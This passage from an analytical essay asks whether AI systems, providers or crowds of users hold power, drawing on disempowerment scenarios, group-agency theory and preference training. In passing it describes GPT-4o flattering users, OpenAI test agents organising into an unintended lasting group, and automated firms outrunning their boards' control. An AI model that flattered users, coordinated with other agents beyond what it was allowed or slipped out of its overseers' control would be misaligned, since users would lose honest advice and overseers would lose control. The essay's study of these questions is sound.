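People could also lose control of a whole economy without anyone taking it. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment as people, or values they endorse, losing influence over decisions and the future course of the systems they live in. This definition doesn't require anyone to gain the influence that is lost. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026) says the ability to steer together "isn't seized in this scenario. It's dissolved." Gilabert's definition also allows for outcomes that no agent has power over. Hayward could still say that the economy had power over people if those people could have remedied the situation together.

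Whether anyone would be left without power depends on the critics' question about owners. If a board could still order its automated firm to stop, it would have power over what the firm did, even if it seldom used that power. If rivals would take over the firm's business within a week of its stopping, the board would have power over its own firm but very little over the economy. In the version of Critch's story where governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war, they could still choose to do so, but hardly any would.

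Whether the boards in Critch's story have power also changes over time. In the first year they could have kept their regular meetings, though they would have lost some business. A few years later they can't tell what their firms are doing, and by the end they can't stop them. Lukes could hold them responsible for the early decisions without saying that they still have power. By his test, companies and governments that have not yet handed over such decisions still do.

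## Could the AI system, or the crowd of users, be the actor?

If a company's board can no longer direct the AI system that runs the company, the system may have the power the board lost. The same question applies on a smaller scale to today's chatbots, because they advise hundreds of millions of people and no employee decides what they say in each conversation. The crowd of users could also be the actor, since its choices and ratings help determine what chatbots are like.

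### Three conditions for a chatbot

By Lazar's rough test, an AI system has power if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is free from another agent's effective control. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. If the system only applies rules that programmers wrote, Lazar thinks it may be just a tool, and the power belongs to the people who installed it. But if it learned its behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, it may exercise power itself. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Yet he also defines such systems as ones "used to exercise power", which suggests that somebody else has it.

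A chatbot meets the first condition in at least some conversations. Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot can affect how willing people are to apologise. Chatbots can also remove options. Lazar mentions image generators that refuse to show a celebrity's face, which leaves the user with no picture and nobody to appeal to.

The second condition depends on what "could do otherwise" means. Random variation is weak evidence that a chatbot meets it. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time, but a roulette wheel could also have stopped at another number, and nobody thinks it has power over gamblers. An answer that changes for a good reason is better evidence. For example, when a woman asks whether to leave her husband and then adds that he hits her, the chatbot's advice should change.

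*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists seven capacities that contribute to it: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. On this view, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has a little agency, while a speck of dust that drifts along the same path has none. An AI system that remembers which films you like, checks the show times and buys a ticket has much more, though for now people still set most of the goals.

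The third condition, freedom from another agent's control, is the hardest for a commercial chatbot to meet. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and later retired the model despite its users' protests. But no company could supervise each of its users' chats. Similarly, a bank manager doesn't sit in on every customer meeting, and a loan officer has some power over applicants even though the manager can dismiss him.

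The loan officer can use that freedom for his own purposes, such as helping a cousin. If a chatbot has no such purposes, it mostly acts on tendencies that its provider gave it and can change. An ordinary chatbot therefore has at most limited power over individual users, while the provider has power over how it treats all of them. That would change if a provider tried to correct its model and couldn't.

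### Is an AI system more like a company or a traffic light?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are already actors in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It compares these systems to companies, which the law came to treat as actors because people were already bargaining with, regulating and adapting to them. It doesn't claim that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

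Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that something functions as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it and respond to its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. For example, a fraud detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the customer's account. They exclude markets, which also influence what people do, because a market has no clear boundary and makes no decision that anyone could trace to a particular source. An AI system has specific algorithms and training data and produces separate outputs, so regulators and customers have something definite to challenge.

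The definition excludes markets because they lack a boundary, though they fit the rest of it well. The manufacturers in Hayek's example had to plan around the price of tin and respond to it, and none of them could override it. But having a boundary is poor evidence of power. A traffic light has a boundary and gives separate signals that drivers have to obey, yet the city that installed it holds the power over those drivers.

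Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that a traffic light is easy to understand and replace. They say some AI systems are functionally independent because even their operators can't fully interpret or predict them, and because organisations rebuild their procedures around a system until removing it becomes very disruptive. The second reason is better, since a factory owner can turn off his boiler without knowing how it works. A hospital that can't treat patients without an AI system can't easily turn it off, even if its staff understand it perfectly. But that dependence may give power to the company that sells the system and can raise its price.

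In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) objects to describing AI systems as agents, arguing that this diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use the systems for their own purposes. He says agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, an alternative course of action, a conscious decision, and responsibility. He argues that an AI system gets its purpose from outside, and that its developers chose even its randomness. If it doesn't do what its operators want, they adjust it, which he takes as further evidence that it is a tool.

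Some of these requirements are too strict. A company makes no conscious decisions either, apart from those of the people in it, yet Rehak holds companies responsible. He also attributes the behavior of AI systems mainly to design decisions and errors, which makes it sound more deliberate than it often is. OpenAI, for example, did not intend to build a model that flattered users. His point about adjustment is more convincing, because OpenAI could replace that model while still working out what had gone wrong.

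Derek Mobley's lawsuit over screening software shows why it might matter whether we call an AI system an actor. He sued Workday rather than its software, which could not pay him damages. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that current law doesn't account for some of the power AI systems have, and that calling the systems actors makes this power easier to see. They aren't trying to excuse companies like Workday, but Rehak expects such language to obscure the companies responsible. Lukes and Hayward had a similar disagreement about whether talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse.

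### Three judges who contradict themselves

A provider can withdraw a model but not its users, so the crowd doesn't fail Lazar's test for the same reason as the chatbot. The crowd has more difficulty meeting the second condition, because although each user could act differently, the crowd can choose to do so only if it can form a view as a group and act on it.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, but that counting its members' opinions isn't enough to make it one. Their argument draws on the discursive dilemma, which *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* explains with the example of three judges who must decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. Legally, he did if the contract forbade a certain act and he committed it.

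| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did he commit it? | Did he break the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court finds by majority vote that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that he did not break the contract.

Larger groups can be much more prone to this. Suppose that each member accepts each of the two premises with probability 0.6, independently of everything else. She accepts the conclusion only if she accepts both premises, so the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Three judges contradict themselves if each holds a different one of the three positions in the table. They can do so in six ways, so the probability is

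6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 12%.

The chance of a contradiction is about 96% in a group of 101. In a group of a million, a contradiction is practically certain, because about 60% of members accept each premise but only about 36% accept the conclusion.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. It then rules against the defendant, although two of the three judges think he didn't break the contract. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and rule in his favour, but then it can't justify the ruling by what most judges think about the premises. List and Pettit proved that if a voting rule accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all members and all questions alike, it will sometimes produce group judgements that are incomplete or inconsistent.

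A group that wants to be consistent therefore sometimes has to overrule its own majority. To do that, it needs to know which questions are connected, remember how it answered them, and have an accepted way of deciding which answer to give up. A court has case files, precedents and rules of procedure for this.

Some philosophers doubt that such procedures make the court an agent in addition to its judges. If the court votes only on the premises, Judge B can save the defendant by pretending to believe that the contract allowed the act. The court's "view" then results from one judge's tactics, and an observer who treated the court as a single mind would misunderstand the ruling. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports a first empirical test of the dilemma, concludes that the dilemma is relevant to how institutions should be designed, not to whether groups have minds. Chatbot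 users have no such institution, so they are not a group agent on either view.

Users as a group can contradict themselves, just as the judges do. Suppose three people get critical replies about their business plans. The first wants honest advice and thinks the criticism is correct, so she gives the reply a thumbs-up. The second wants honest advice but thinks the criticism is wrong, and the third thinks it is correct but wants encouragement, so both give a thumbs-down. Most of them want honesty and most think the criticism is correct, but most rate the reply badly. They can't fix the contradiction because they don't know about one another. The provider sees two thumbs-down and one thumbs-up, and may conclude that criticism is a mistake.

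### Pooled ratings as an election

A provider that trains a chatbot on ratings in effect combines them with a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference training ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. Preference training ranks answers by the average probability that a rater prefers them to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and random pairs of answers, so real training only approximates the rule.

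Suppose a chatbot could respond to a business plan with praise, a mixed reply or blunt criticism. Three of five raters rank praise first, the mixed reply second and blunt criticism third. The other two rank the mixed reply first, blunt criticism second and praise third.

| | Share who prefer it to praise | Share who prefer it to the mixed reply | Share who prefer it to blunt criticism | Average |
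|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt criticism | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply wins, although most raters prefer praise. If the developers leave out blunt criticism, praise wins by 60% to 40%, even though no rater has changed her mind and blunt criticism was nobody's first choice. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore change the result, much as the AI system that drew up the charity's shortlist could.

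The count also leaves out how much the result matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college, a result that nobody in the example wants.

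Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like praise pretended to like the mixed reply least, praise would win with 60%, ahead of blunt criticism with 50%. To plan this, they would have to know how the others were rating and how the company used the ratings, and someone who taps a thumbs-up on her phone knows neither.

The provider decides whose ratings to collect, which answers to compare, how much the ratings count, and whether to use this voting rule. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that changing the rule can make a real difference. They trained preference models on comparisons in which raters had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Then they tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

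Two models learned from the same ratings. The standard one scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. The other estimated a range of possible scores for each answer, and when the researchers judged answers by the low end of that range, the figure dropped to 13%. Accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

Pooled ratings supply a decision procedure, but the provider controls it. The provider is like a government that polls its citizens but chooses the questions, keeps the results secret and decides afterwards whether to follow them. Such a government may govern more to its citizens' taste than one that never asks, but it hasn't given them power over its decisions. Users would come closer to having that power if they could see the pooled results and the provider had bound itself to follow them. Even then, pooling wouldn't ensure that the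 winning answers were consistent, since users could rate highly both a promise to be honest and flattery that breaks it.

### Does it help to assume an aim?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test, under which we can treat something as having beliefs and aims if that helps us predict what it will do. A chess player can better predict a computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. Similarly, someone who assumes that a chatbot wants to please her will correctly predict many of its replies.

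The assumption works less well for crowds. One of the crowds in Granovetter's square produced 100 rioters and the other produced one. People's individual thresholds predict both results, whereas assuming that each crowd collectively wanted to riot would predict similar results. Assuming that users collectively want flattery predicts that they will rate flattering replies highly, but so does a count of what each user likes. It also suggests that they would act together if somebody got in their way, but if a provider removed the thumbs-up button, most of them would probably just stop rating.

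Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply Dennett's test to groups of AI systems. A single termite probably has no aim of building a mound, but we may be able to predict the colony's behaviour very well by assuming that it has one. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency, and distinguish it from cases where many small effects add up. In their hypothetical example, each moderation bot on a social network tries only to keep users engaged or to filter out unwanted posts, but together the bots could shift users' political views as if they were aiming to. In 2025 they called such possibilities speculative and knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

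There is less reason to attribute a common aim to the bots than to the termites. If part of a mound collapses, the colony repairs it, as one would expect if it were trying to keep a mound. A researcher could test whether the bots had a common aim by changing the mix of posts so that users' opinions drifted back. If the bots then changed their behaviour in ways that restored the shift, it would be useful to say that they had an aim. Otherwise, the shift was probably a side effect.

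Some processes recover from interference although nobody is inclined to call them agents. The main example of an agent-agnostic process is competition that pushes firms to automate, which continues after one firm drops out. The assumption that "the economy wants to automate" would predict the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* rather well, but Critch declines to call such processes agents because he thinks it would cause "more confusion than it's worth". For readers who still want to call them agents, he offers an informal definition with two conditions. The process's boundary must cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and the process must tend to keep working if somebody interferes with one of those agents.

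A traffic jam arguably meets both conditions, since it includes part of what each driver does and continues if one car leaves. But it fails Dennett's test, because assuming that the jam wants something doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the number of cars. Critch's caution also has a practical advantage, because people can bargain with an agent, threaten it or change its mind, but they can't do this with competition.

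### What roles and promises add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves into a lasting group, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, describes the group as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". It had no stable membership or unified way of making decisions, and outsiders had no way to hold it responsible, so it was not a corporate agent like a company or a court. But it had roles, conventions and commitments, and some members treated these as reasons to act. It may therefore be the kind of case that Hammond and colleagues had not found a year earlier.

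A role is a task that somebody else can take over. If the treasurer of a tenants' union moves away, the union elects another and continues its campaign. Someone who stops using a chatbot leaves no task for anybody else to take over.

Communication lets people act on what others intend as well as on what others have already done. In Granovetter's altered crowd, two people had a threshold of 2, and both stayed out because they saw only one rioter. If they had talked, they could have agreed to join at the same time, and each would then have had two companions. The rest of the crowd would have followed one by one. A conversation between two people can therefore change what the whole crowd does without changing anyone's threshold.

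When people make a commitment to others, the others can hold them to it. A union member who promised to join a strike but went to work owes the other members an explanation. Grinbaum points out that markets, too, exist only through people's actions and still constrain them, but market participants need not have promised each other anything. A manufacturer who keeps using expensive tin only loses money, and other manufacturers can't accuse him of breaking his word. Similarly, someone who changes her mind about a chatbot owes other users no explanation, because she never made them a promise.

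The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o could at least talk to one another. To become a group agent, they would also have needed rules for who belonged, a way to decide what they wanted and a means of acting on it. They could have started with a conditional pledge, in which subscribers promise to cancel in the same week only if 100,000 others sign. Nobody would have had to give up the chatbot alone, and the organisers would have learned how many people would follow, much as the organiser in the square knew everyone's threshold. The provider would also have had somebody to negotiate with.

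Such a group would be accountable for its demands. If it voted for a more flattering chatbot and got one, the group would have chosen that outcome.
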